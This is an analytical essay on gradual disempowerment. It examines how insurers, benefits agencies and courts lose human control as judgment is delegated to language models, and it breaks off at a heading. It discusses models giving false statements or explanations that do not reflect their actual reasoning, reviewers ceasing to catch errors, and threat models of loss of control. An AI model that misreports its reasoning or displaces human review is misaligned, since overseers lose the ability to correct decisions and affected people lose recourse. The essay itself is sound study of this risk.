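# Gradual disempowerment through the delegation of institutional judgment to AI

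## Institutional judgment and how it passes to machines

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), mainly for economies, cultures and states, and remarked in passing that a similar argument could cover law. Courts, insurers and public agencies depend on people to read a rule, a text or a record and apply it to a case, which AI now does fairly well. When one of these people decides in the institution's name, the decision is an institutional judgment.

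The best-known institutional judgments are court rulings, but most are small decisions that nobody publishes. A claims handler decides whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. A clerk decides whether to accept a form that came a day late. Far more people encounter the law this way than in front of a judge, and the officials they deal with have some discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, who popularised the term "street-level bureaucracy" in 1980, argued that policy ultimately depends on the people who carry it out, so police officers and social workers are policy makers too. Their rules are general and they have too little time for their cases, so they decide for themselves whom to believe and when to overlook a missing document. If the caseworkers in one benefits office routinely accept a landlord's letter as proof of address, that becomes the rule in that office, even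 if the manual says otherwise.

(Courts take this discretion seriously enough to police it. In Singapore, for example, the High Court can quash a public authority's decision if the authority stuck rigidly to its own policy without giving the case genuine consideration, or if it wrongly handed its statutory power to another body. A private insurer answers to contract law and its regulator instead.)

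### Fact, interpretation and normative judgment

An ordinary insurance claim might begin when a homeowner returns from several weeks in hospital to find the kitchen floor ruined, because a pipe joint under the sink failed while the house was empty. The policy covers "sudden and accidental" escape of water, but it also requires the policyholder to report damage within 30 days of when it began. The homeowner reports it on day 41.

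How long the joint leaked is a question of fact, which a plumber can probably answer from the water meter readings. Whether "sudden" describes the failure of the joint, which took a second, or the soaking of the floor, which took weeks, is a question of interpretation, which means working out what a text or its authors meant. Whether to hold a person who was in hospital to the 30-day limit is a normative judgment, a decision about what ought to be done or enforced. Reading the clause again won't help with that decision, because the meaning of "30 days" is already clear.

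People often confuse interpretation with normative judgment, partly because both can be expressed in the same words. "The policy does not pay for this" can report what a clause in an insurance policy means, or it can announce a choice to enforce the clause against this person. Some words in the text also raise normative questions themselves, as when a policy requires the homeowner to take "reasonable" steps to prevent damage. Even if the drafters explained at length what they had in mind, that would not settle whether a person should be expected to shut off the water on the way to an ambulance.

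A rough test is to imagine asking the drafters what they meant and getting an honest, complete answer. The question is one of interpretation if that answer would settle it, and anything left unsettled is normative. The test is imperfect because the homeowner never negotiated this policy, and it is also a normative question whether the insurer's meaning should count or the meaning an ordinary buyer would take from the words. Many legal systems read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. Lawyers treat this as interpretation, but it is at least partly a rule about who should bear the loss from bad drafting.

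The line is even harder to see when the text doesn't cover the question. If the policy has no term about hotel bills during the repairs, and the parties disagree about them, someone has to supply one. This is gap filling (lawyers also call it construction), and it can look like reading the policy even though there is no relevant term to read.

Delegation means letting another person or system do part or all of the work of reaching a decision. A handler who gives an AI system the whole file and asks "is this claim covered?" gets back a single answer in an even tone. That answer may rest on a finding about the leak, a reading of "sudden" and a view about sick people and deadlines, but the handler can't tell from its form which of these determined it.

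### One claim at four stages of delegation

The AI system here is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow written instructions. It can summarise a file or draft a letter in seconds, but it can also make a false statement or cite a court case that never existed as fluently as it states facts. An insurer might use such a model on the homeowner's claim in four ways, each handing it more of the work than the last.

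When a model is used only for retrieval, it finds the documents for an insurance claim: the policy, the plumber's report, the meter readings and earlier claims on the house. The claims handler decides what the question is, reads the papers, writes the reasons and signs the letter, and the homeowner can complain about the handler by name. The model still has some influence, because the handler can't weigh a document it didn't find. If the search missed the hospital's admission letter because it was sent as a photograph, the file shows that the homeowner reported late but doesn't show why. The homeowner can catch this mistake by asking whether anyone read the letter.

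At the **drafting** stage, the model also condenses the file to a page and drafts the reply. The handler still decides and answers for the result, but the model now does part of the framing and supplies some of the reasons. A summary that opens with "gradual leak, late notification" favors one reading of "sudden" before the handler has read the policy, and it puts the deadline ahead of the hospital stay. A person who edits a draft looks for errors in what is there and can easily miss what the draft leaves out.

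When the model makes a **recommendation**, it proposes an outcome, such as "deny: reported after deadline", with a paragraph of explanation, and the handler approves or overrides it. The model has framed the question and written the reasons, which the handler adopts by approving. The explanation is also generated by the model and may not describe what actually produced the recommendation. The handler is still formally responsible for the denial, as before.

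This arrangement is human review, often called having a "human in the loop", in which a person checks or approves an AI output before it takes effect. How much control it gives depends on practical details, such as whether the handler can open the original file and whether a manager discourages overrides. The most important detail is time. If the insurer sends each handler 80 recommendations in an eight-hour day, the handler has six minutes for each, including time to read the plumber's report. That may be long enough to check that a recommendation is coherent, but too short to notice that it is wrong.

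Even a diligent handler with plenty of time can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If the last two hundred recommendations were fine, reading the next one closely feels like wasted effort. It usually is, so the handler may stop checking closely and miss a recommendation that is wrong.

The model denies a homeowner's insurance claim, writes the reasons and sends the letter. A person hears appeals. The insurer's staff framed the question months earlier, when they configured the system, without any particular homeowner in mind. The company is still legally liable, but no employee decided this claim, so there is no one to ask why they denied it. The appeal officer is responsible only for the appeals.

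The homeowner's position has changed more than the insurer's. The homeowner now has to work out that the hospital stay might matter and say so in writing before the deadline. Someone who simply accepts the denial never reaches a person. An appeal also comes after the denial has taken effect, so it is not human review in the sense above, though companies may well describe both as human oversight. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that private health insurers in the United States already make wide use of algorithms to approve and deny coverage.

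Little separates these stages. If an insurer changes a setting so that an AI's recommendation takes effect unless a handler objects within a day, it has moved most of the way from letting the AI recommend to letting it decide.

### Many small errors or one large one

A fair comparison has to count human handlers' mistakes too, but those are less likely to affect every claim at once. Suppose 1,000 claims in a year depend on the meaning of the word "sudden", and 20 handlers take 50 each. If three of the handlers read the word too narrowly, the insurer wrongly denies 150 claims. Now suppose one model handles all 1,000, with a 15% chance of settling on the narrow reading and applying it every time. The expected number of wrong denials is still 150, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

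Correlated error occurs when several models, or many users of one model, go wrong in the same cases and in the same direction. The combined harm can be large, and the error is hard to notice. When 20 handlers decide insurance claims, a homeowner who gets nothing may have a neighbour who was paid for the same kind of leak, and can cite the difference in a complaint. When one model decides every claim, both neighbours get the same answer, so a mistake looks like consistency. If the appeal officer consults the same model, the appeal repeats the mistake.

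Relying on a single model also has advantages. People want institutions to treat like claims alike, and an insurer that finds a fault in its one model can correct every later claim at once, which is easier than retraining three handlers. That benefit depends on somebody finding the fault. For courts, Schneier and Sanders are open to independent judges choosing their own models as tools, but remain concerned about a single dominant product, built and run by a large technology company, spreading through the whole judiciary.

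### How capable the models are, and who uses them

The best models do well on short, well-defined legal questions. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October 2026, with 88.56% on LegalBench, a broad collection of legal reasoning tasks. The next two models were within 0.3 points of it, and a Google model from March 2025 scores 84.32%, so the test no longer separates old models from new ones very well. Scores are lower on 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law, where the top model had 75.44% at the end of October, according to Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

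Comparisons with people are rarer. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes one in which sixteen professors answered 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. The model's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors were judging explanations of law, which is a different task from deciding a disputed claim on a messy file, but the result strongly suggests that the models do more than sound like lawyers. Developers are now selling directly to the legal market. On 17 November, OpenAI announced in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) that its legal configuration had come first in an evaluation across 24 areas of law, and that all its enterprise customers could request access.

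The models do worse when a task depends on local details or is a whole piece of someone's job. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for sending people to the right local service. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real non-legal tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Handling a claim from start to finish is probably more like those tasks than like a LegalBench question.

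Lawyers have not waited for the gap to close. Surveys give very different figures for adoption, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals | any use of AI | 94% |
| Bloomberg Law | over 700 lawyers | use at work | 83% |
| Law360 | law firm attorneys | use at least weekly | 70% |
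| Blake | US firms with 20 or more lawyers | full rollout across several practice areas | 28% |

AI use has risen on every measure that has an earlier figure. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law firm attorneys who use AI three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Full rollout rose from 11% to 28% of firms over a year, and from 23% to 56% of firms with 150 or more lawyers, according to an industry report cited in Blake's *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (2026). Competition is the main reason firms adopt AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

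Concern about AI's accuracy has grown along with its use. In *Scaling up*, a survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, 83% of respondents worried about inaccurate output, up from 57% at the start of 2024, and 52% worried about becoming too reliant on AI. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) cites LexisNexis data in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms call themselves completely dependent on AI for their work.

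Judges are more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 (22%) replied. Just over 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%), so most of this use was at the retrieval and drafting stages. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers. The judges who replied may differ from those who didn't, and the figures are a year old. *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that by March 2026 federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, and that one magistrate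 judge in Florida had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up. Judges may not have to disclose such use, Schneier and Sanders note, so outsiders mostly know only what judges choose to tell them.

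## The argument that reasonable delegations add up to a loss of control

People who make the gradual disempowerment argument worry that an institution could lose control through a long series of delegations to AI, each of which made sense at the time. The argument doesn't require any single delegation to cause that loss. A judge who looks up a point with an AI tool during a hearing is still in charge of the hearing, and an insurer that lets a model draft its letters still runs its own claims department.

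### Control through votes and control through need

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the version of their paper that appeared at a machine learning conference, make six general claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
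3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company that grows rich from automation, for example, can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
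6. If enough systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

For courts and agencies, the important part of the argument concerns the influence people have because an institution needs them. Suppose a minister tells a benefits agency to stop paying a group of people who are legally entitled to the money. Voters can punish the minister at the next election, but that may be three years away. Long before then, the order has to pass through several hundred caseworkers, and some of them will refuse, ask for it in writing or ring a journalist. Caseworkers are a check on ministers, though no constitution lists them as one, because the agency can't pay or refuse anybody without them. If a model processes the payments, the minister needs only the few people who maintain it. Voters may also take longer to find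 out, because the caseworkers would have told them.

(This kind of influence isn't always benign. The same caseworkers can drag their feet over a lawful order, or lose the files of people they dislike.)

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to use less human labour, and those who resist to eventually lose out to those who don't. For example, an insurer that settles claims with a tenth of the staff can charge lower premiums and take customers from a rival that kept its handlers. Courts face less of this pressure, because a criminal defendant can't choose a cheaper court. But courts have backlogs and budgets, and a justice minister who hears that another region cleared its backlog with AI drafts will ask why this one hasn't. Private arbitration is closer to insurance, since the parties choose where to take their dispute and pay for it themselves.

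The paper also distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems but may still live well, perhaps better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Relative disempowerment in a benefits office might mean that claimants get correct payments faster than ever, but no caseworker, minister or voter could change how the office decides. Most people who dealt with the office would be happy with it, so it would be hard to organise opposition.

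Kulveit and colleagues say little about law itself. They suggest that politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is", so that people stay sovereign in name while AI systems do much of the work of carrying out the law. They don't explain how this would come about if judges were competent and wanted to stay in charge.

### How good advice can wear down a judge

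In his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the judge's own judgment. This is a harder case than the one most writing about AI and decisions addresses, in which the machine makes mistakes. The essay's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026).

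When a machine is more accurate than a judge, the judge should usually follow its advice. If the machine gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the judge gets 90, the machine is right more often when they disagree, so a judge who overrides it on a hunch will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. The harm comes from repetition, because a judge who follows good advice for twenty years gets little practice at deciding alone. The result may be skill loss, the decline of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it.

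Institutions can speed this up by requiring reasons only from those who depart from the machine's recommendation. A judge can follow the recommendation with just a signature, but has to write a page to depart from it and risks looking foolish on appeal. When the judge has forty files left and a mild doubt about one of them, letting the doubt go is often the sensible choice.

Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on others' judgment largely on a lack of courage, and urged them to think for themselves. Smith argues that this explanation doesn't fit the judge, who became dependent through a series of sound decisions. If that is right, the remedy has to come from changing how the institution arranges the work, since telling judges to be braver or more vigilant won't help much.

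Smith gives different reasons for preserving human judgment in private and official decisions, even if a machine's judgment is better. People deciding their own affairs can weigh how much they value taking part. An official deciding for others can't appeal to that value, because a judge's satisfaction in judging doesn't justify giving a litigant a worse decision. The reason must be the litigant's own claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. Smith concludes that a judge may use a machine's analysis but must adopt it as their own rather than merely sign it.

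It is hard to tell from outside whether a judge has adopted an AI's reasoning or only signed its output, since the signature is the same either way. One plausible test is whether the judge could explain to the losing party, without consulting the output, why they lost and what was wrong with their best argument.

Even a judge who passes this test can lose control earlier, because systems that prepare the record can determine which questions officials consider. If the summary of the burst pipe claim leaves out the hospital stay, the handler can read the policy carefully and defend the denial to anyone without learning that there was a second question. Smith points out that a review of outcomes can't detect this. An auditor who works from the same summary will agree with the handler and record the decision as correct.

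Smith also expects the benefits of preserving human judgment to become harder to measure as machines improve. This is probably true, but it's awkward for the argument. If the benefits become too small to measure, those who want to keep human judgment will have to rely on the litigant's claim to an answerable office, and anyone unpersuaded by that claim will see only the drawbacks of keeping it.

### What happens to everyone else

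In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) worry about alienation, where people stop taking part in the legal system and may even lose interest in it. Jury service, for example, is unpopular, but it gives ordinary citizens some control over the courts and teaches them some law. If AI systems weigh witnesses' credibility and set the punishment, computer scientists and companies will understand and run the process, and the public will lose that control and education.

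They consider a substitute, in which the public helps set the rules that AI adjudicators follow, much as US agencies invite comments on draft regulations. They doubt it would do much, because the existing comment procedures have drawn only limited public involvement.

They also worry that the law will change to suit AI. They contrast equitable justice, which leaves room for moral judgment about the individual case, with codified justice, which applies standard rules uniformly. AI makes codified justice cheaper, so institutions will tend to want more of it. For example, murder law may ask whether the killer had a "malignant heart". If a machine could handle everything else in a murder trial, that requirement would start to seem an expensive distraction, and a legislature might redefine murder in terms that a machine can apply. A later government that wanted human judges back would then have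 to change the law of murder as well as restaff the courts.

Re and Solow-Niederman wrote this before current language models existed, and they expected AI to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as remorse. A current model can read a defendant's letter and discuss remorse at length, so the pressure to simplify the law to suit AI is probably weaker than it looked in 2019, though the pressure from cost remains.

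A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, compares the problem their article describes to video refereeing in football. The video generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but the referee treats it only as advice on penalties and sendings-off, where a sense of fairness matters. Football therefore already divides decisions roughly between fact and normative judgment, yet the reviewer still sees a risk that video will tilt the whole game towards codified justice.

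### Five premises and what would count against them

For institutions that make routine judgments, the argument comes down to five premises.

1. Institutions that hand judgments to AI save time or money, and the others come under pressure to follow. Evidence against this would be insurers or tribunals that kept people deciding long after a cheap and capable model was available, and lost neither customers nor funding.
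2. Officials who get good recommendations stop forming their own view. If this is wrong, reviewers should go on catching errors that someone has planted in the files, even after months of sound recommendations.
3. Officials who stop forming their own view become less able to form one, and their successors never learn how. Researchers can test this by taking the model away, as several experiments have done. It would count against the premise if people who had used a model for years decided as well without it as they did at the start.
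4. When fewer people can judge a decision for themselves, fewer can challenge it effectively. Evidence against this would be appeals that keep overturning wrong decisions as reliably as before. AI might even help here, since a homeowner with a language model can write a much better appeal than most homeowners could write alone.
5. By the time an institution discovers a serious problem, going back costs more than it is willing to pay. Successful reversals count against this, and Australia's welfare system provides a large one. A reversal is stronger evidence if the people who used to do the work by hand had already left.

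The claim that the loss is hard to undo rests on the fourth and fifth premises. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) connects them by arguing that each time an institution bypasses people, it loses some capacity for judgment, until people are left with their votes and formal authority but not the expertise and standing to contest the machines' decisions. The paper describes a coherent mechanism, but its conclusion that the loss becomes irreversible needs separate evidence.

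The conclusion needs all five premises, which makes it more fragile than it sounds when told as a story. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true in a given institution, and the five were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only about 17%. The real figure would be higher because the premises aren't independent: officials who defer more will presumably lose more skill. But each premise still needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about permanent disempowerment in general, arguing that delegation alone doesn't establish it because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

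Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, have since helped gather some evidence on deference for *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgment or a decision that depended on personal values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

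That last finding fits the second premise fairly well, since it suggests that people can like handing over judgments they might later wish they had kept. It's weak evidence about institutions, though. A caseworker has a manual, a supervisor and a legal duty to the claimant, unlike someone who asks a chatbot what to text a partner. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

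### A tribunal that improves while its reviewers stop correcting it

An institution could get better results and lose human control at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a tribunal decides 10,000 cases a year. A model drafts each decision and a human reviewer checks it.

At first, 5% of the drafts are wrong, or 500 cases. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so they correct 300 cases and 200 wrong decisions stand. A few years later the model is better and only 2% of its drafts are wrong, or 200 cases. Reviewers now catch 20% of the errors, so they correct 40 cases and 160 wrong decisions stand. Wrong decisions have fallen by a fifth, but reviewers now correct one case in 250, down from one in 33.

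The tribunal's annual report would show this as progress, and it is progress for the parties. The risk appears if the model gets worse again, perhaps because the law changes or a supplier replaces the model with a cheaper one.

| | At first | Later | Later, if the model slips back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% | 20% |
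| Errors corrected | 300 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 200 | 160 | 400 |

With the model back at its original error rate, the tribunal makes twice as many wrong decisions as it did at the start. If reviewers catch 20% of errors, a much smaller rise in the model's error rate, from 2% to 2.5%, is enough to return the tribunal to the original 200 wrong decisions.

However, the share of errors that reviewers catch could fall from 60% to 20% even if their skill had not changed. Suppose that 300 of the original 500 errors were easy to spot and 200 were hard, and that reviewers always catch the easy ones and never the hard ones. If the improved model makes 40 easy errors and 160 hard ones, they will catch 20%. If the model gets worse and makes the original mix of 500 errors again, they will catch 300 and only 200 will go uncaught.

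The tribunal can't tell from its correction figures which of these is true. It could find out by planting some of the old, easy errors in this year's files and counting how many the reviewers notice. This takes some staff time, and a tribunal that is pleased with its results has little reason to do it.

The example so far also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. At first that adds 95 errors while the reviewers correct 300, so review is still worthwhile. Later it adds 98 while they correct only 40, so the tribunal gets 258 decisions wrong with review and would get 200 wrong without it. A responsible tribunal president who saw these figures would have a good case for abolishing the review. That would be a reasonable delegation, and nobody in the example has been lazy or careless.

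### Clerks, experts and biased judges

Institutions have always delegated. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and rely on engineers and doctors for facts they could not work out themselves. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) discusses systems in which an AI assists the judge as "a kind of career law clerk", a comparison from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Courts have survived delegating work to clerks, so it isn't obvious why they shouldn't survive delegating it to AI.

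Clerking also trains people. A young lawyer who drafts opinions for a year learns how to decide cases, and some clerks become judges. When a model writes the drafts instead, nobody learns from the work. The objection is stronger for courts that use career clerks, who stay in the job for decades and so are a closer match for the AI. But clerks are also separate people who make different mistakes, and a judge can ask one what really led to a conclusion. The other side can usually cross-examine an expert or call its own.

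The objection does show that signing a decision without adopting it as one's own is a problem that predates AI. Litigants already had reason to complain about a judge who signed clerks' drafts without reading them, and a rule against signing AI drafts unread should probably cover clerks' drafts too.

Others object that human judges are hardly worth protecting, because they have biases and interests of their own and two judges can treat the same case quite differently. Re and Solow-Niederman accept much of this. They suggest that AI could help by making people look harder at how judges behave, though they worry that the courts could lose legitimacy if people don't like what they see.

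Human bias doesn't refute Smith's argument, which already assumes that the machine is better. What it does is raise the price of following his advice. In the invented tribunal, keeping the review means 58 extra wrong decisions a year, and each of them happens to somebody. Smith can reply that those people had a claim to a decision by an answerable office. But if the claim belongs to the litigant, then presumably the litigant can give it up, and plenty of people waiting on a benefits decision would take the better odds. The difficulty is that their choices affect others. If nearly everyone waives human judgment, the tribunal will have too few cases to keep its judges in practice for the people who don't. (Some lawyers think that judging must be human whatever the error rates, which is a different argument.)

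### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, the long process in which people and organisations adopt those products. In law, a new language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is a product, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, with people and organisations mostly in control throughout.

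How quickly institutions will delegate judgment to AI is open to question. Full rollout of generative AI at larger US law firms more than doubled in a year, but a firm can give everyone a drafting tool without letting it decide anything. Letting a model decide cases may well take much longer, because it usually requires a change in the law or at least a manager who will take the blame.

Slow adoption doesn't clearly make a loss of control less likely. Its main benefit is that it gives people time to notice problems and respond, but it also gives experienced staff time to retire. If a tribunal takes twenty years to move from retrieval to automatic decisions, most of the people working there at the end will have trained with the model from the start. After a sudden switch, the existing staff would still remember how to do the job themselves.

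Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a better reason for optimism, or at least for doubting the forecast. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests that people organise and fight over new technologies, sometimes successfully. This seems right about law in particular. Lawyers have a financial reason to object, because they lose income when claims stop going to hearings, and a single claimant with a good case can challenge a whole scheme in court.

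Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that pressure on one system spreads to the others, so people who hope to protect the economy through politics find companies using their growing wealth to influence politics. The two sides therefore disagree about which forces are stronger, and neither has measured them. Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

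### Delegation to an AI that wants the right things

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, asks why handing decisions to AI should count as a loss. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent. If an AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves want, it could carry out their wishes better than they could. Refusing to hand decisions over might then be a grave mistake. On this view, a homeowner whose claim gets a quick and correct answer has gained control over their life, regardless of who or what decided the claim.

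This works well for a person who delegates to their own assistant, but less well when an institution delegates, because the homeowner didn't choose the insurer's model and the model doesn't serve the homeowner. A model perfectly aligned with the insurer could still reject every late claim if the insurer wanted that. Similarly, an obedient model at the benefits agency would carry out the minister's unlawful order faster than any caseworker.

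Davidson would probably call this a problem of power concentration, because he thinks that if AI is aligned, the people who formally run states and companies will keep their power while others lose theirs. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is an important correction to the 2025 paper, which is about humanity as a whole. It matters much less to a claimant who can't get a wrong decision changed, because their position is the same whether the power has gone to a minister or to nobody.

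In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors defends the stronger claim that even giving everyone a fully aligned AI representative might not be enough to prevent a loss of control, because people can all want to stop an arms race and still fail to agree on how. The author isn't certain, and says the crux is whether such coordination problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Litigation would be a good place to look for an answer. If both sides have excellent AI lawyers, they may settle in an afternoon because they agree about who would win, or they may file ten times as many motions because motions have become cheap.

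How much alignment an institution needs from an AI depends on how much it delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a rational person would let an AI make any decision, whatever it is. If the two share the same values, the person must trust the AI's beliefs totally, and if their values differ at all, the alignment must be near perfect. Few institutions should expect to meet that standard, but an insurer that wants to know when a leak began doesn't have to. It needs the model to be reliable about water meters, which it can check.

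### From lost skill to catastrophe

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), one researcher called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A claims handler who can no longer read a policy without help is a much smaller problem, and it's fair to ask how problems of that size could lead to the larger one.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters or to act on their own values. By that standard, a handler who can no longer work out a leak date from meter readings has probably lost nothing important, but one who can no longer tell when it would be wrong to enforce a deadline has lost something that matters.

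Even then, the loss would become permanent and general only if other offices lost the same ability, the courts above them stopped catching the mistakes, and nobody was left who could teach the work again. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this last condition as decisive, since they count disempowerment as existential only once people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A country could relearn the work from retired judges, old case files or foreign courts that never automated, so it would have to lose or ignore all of them before the loss became permanent.

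Expert estimates do little to settle how likely this whole chain of events is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant gave a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if things continue as they are and 5% with practical safeguards, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. This is one person's estimate. The participant went no lower because they thought cheap safeguards seldom deal with failures of whole systems.

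The legal version of the argument therefore gives little support to the claim about extinction, but it doesn't depend on that claim. If a benefits agency can no longer tell when its own decisions are wrong, the people who depend on it have a serious problem even if every other institution in the country is working properly. The five premises can be true of some agencies and not others. Checking them requires appeal records and results from planted errors, which an agency could start collecting this year.

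## Judges who ask language models what words mean

Since 2024 a few American judges have asked chatbots questions while deciding cases and included the answers in their opinions. Outsiders seldom see an official consult a model, so these opinions are useful evidence on whether officials who get plausible advice stop forming their own views. So far the judges have continued to form their own, and in the three best-known cases the chatbot's answer did not change who won.

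Two of the cases raised a question of ordinary meaning. American courts usually read a word in a contract or statute as an ordinary person would, unless something suggests a technical sense. The standard example is whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. Judges have long relied on dictionaries and their own sense of the language to answer such questions, and a language model trained on billions of sentences seems like a natural addition.

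### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's back garden. A girl later hurt her face on the wooden board around it, and her father sued. Snell's liability policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping", and his insurer refused to defend him. Judge Kevin Newsom joined the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) and wrote a separate opinion about how he had tried to work out whether the job was landscaping.

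The dictionaries left him unsure whether an improvement had to be natural or decorative to count as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the instinct. So a clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths, fences and water features as examples. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and the answer was that it can be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline.

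Snell still lost, because he had ticked "No" on his insurance application when asked whether he built or put up recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The court therefore never had to decide what "landscaping" means. Nobody had given the chatbot the application, so anyone who relied on its second answer would have expected Snell to win.

Newsom came to think that only his first question, about how people use a word, was proper. A model, like a dictionary, can help answer that, but he doesn't want it applying the word to the facts of a case. This limit is sensible but easy to overstep, because the two questions look much alike on the screen. Newsom himself had asked the second right after the first, to make sure he wasn't adopting a definition just because it suited him.

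A few months later, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024), Newsom asked only the general question. Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute, without touching anyone. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the seriousness of a robbery by two levels if the robber "physically restrained" a person. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each in fresh chats. He repeated the question because Claude had earlier given him two differently worded answers.

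All thirty answers centred on something tangible, such as hands, handcuffs or a locked room. This matched Newsom's reading and that of a colleague who had looked up the two words separately and combined the definitions.

The answers are less conclusive than their number suggests. Several of Claude's answers included blocking a person's path as a form of physical restraint, and a prosecutor could argue that a man with a gun does that. The answer closest to the dispute came from an extra run, in which a clerk set the model's randomness to zero. That answer contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics". But Newsom hadn't asked any of the models about a gun, so he still had to decide for himself whether pointing one at a cashier is more like using a strap or making a threat.

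He decided that it didn't count as physical restraint. The other two judges agreed, and three chatbots' answers matched their reading. The judges still upheld Deleon's longer sentence, because earlier panels of their court had applied the phrase to any robber who leaves a victim no alternative but to comply, and a later panel can't overrule them. Interpreting the text is only part of deciding a case, and it is the only part a model does when it answers a question about a phrase.

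### The dog in the hot car

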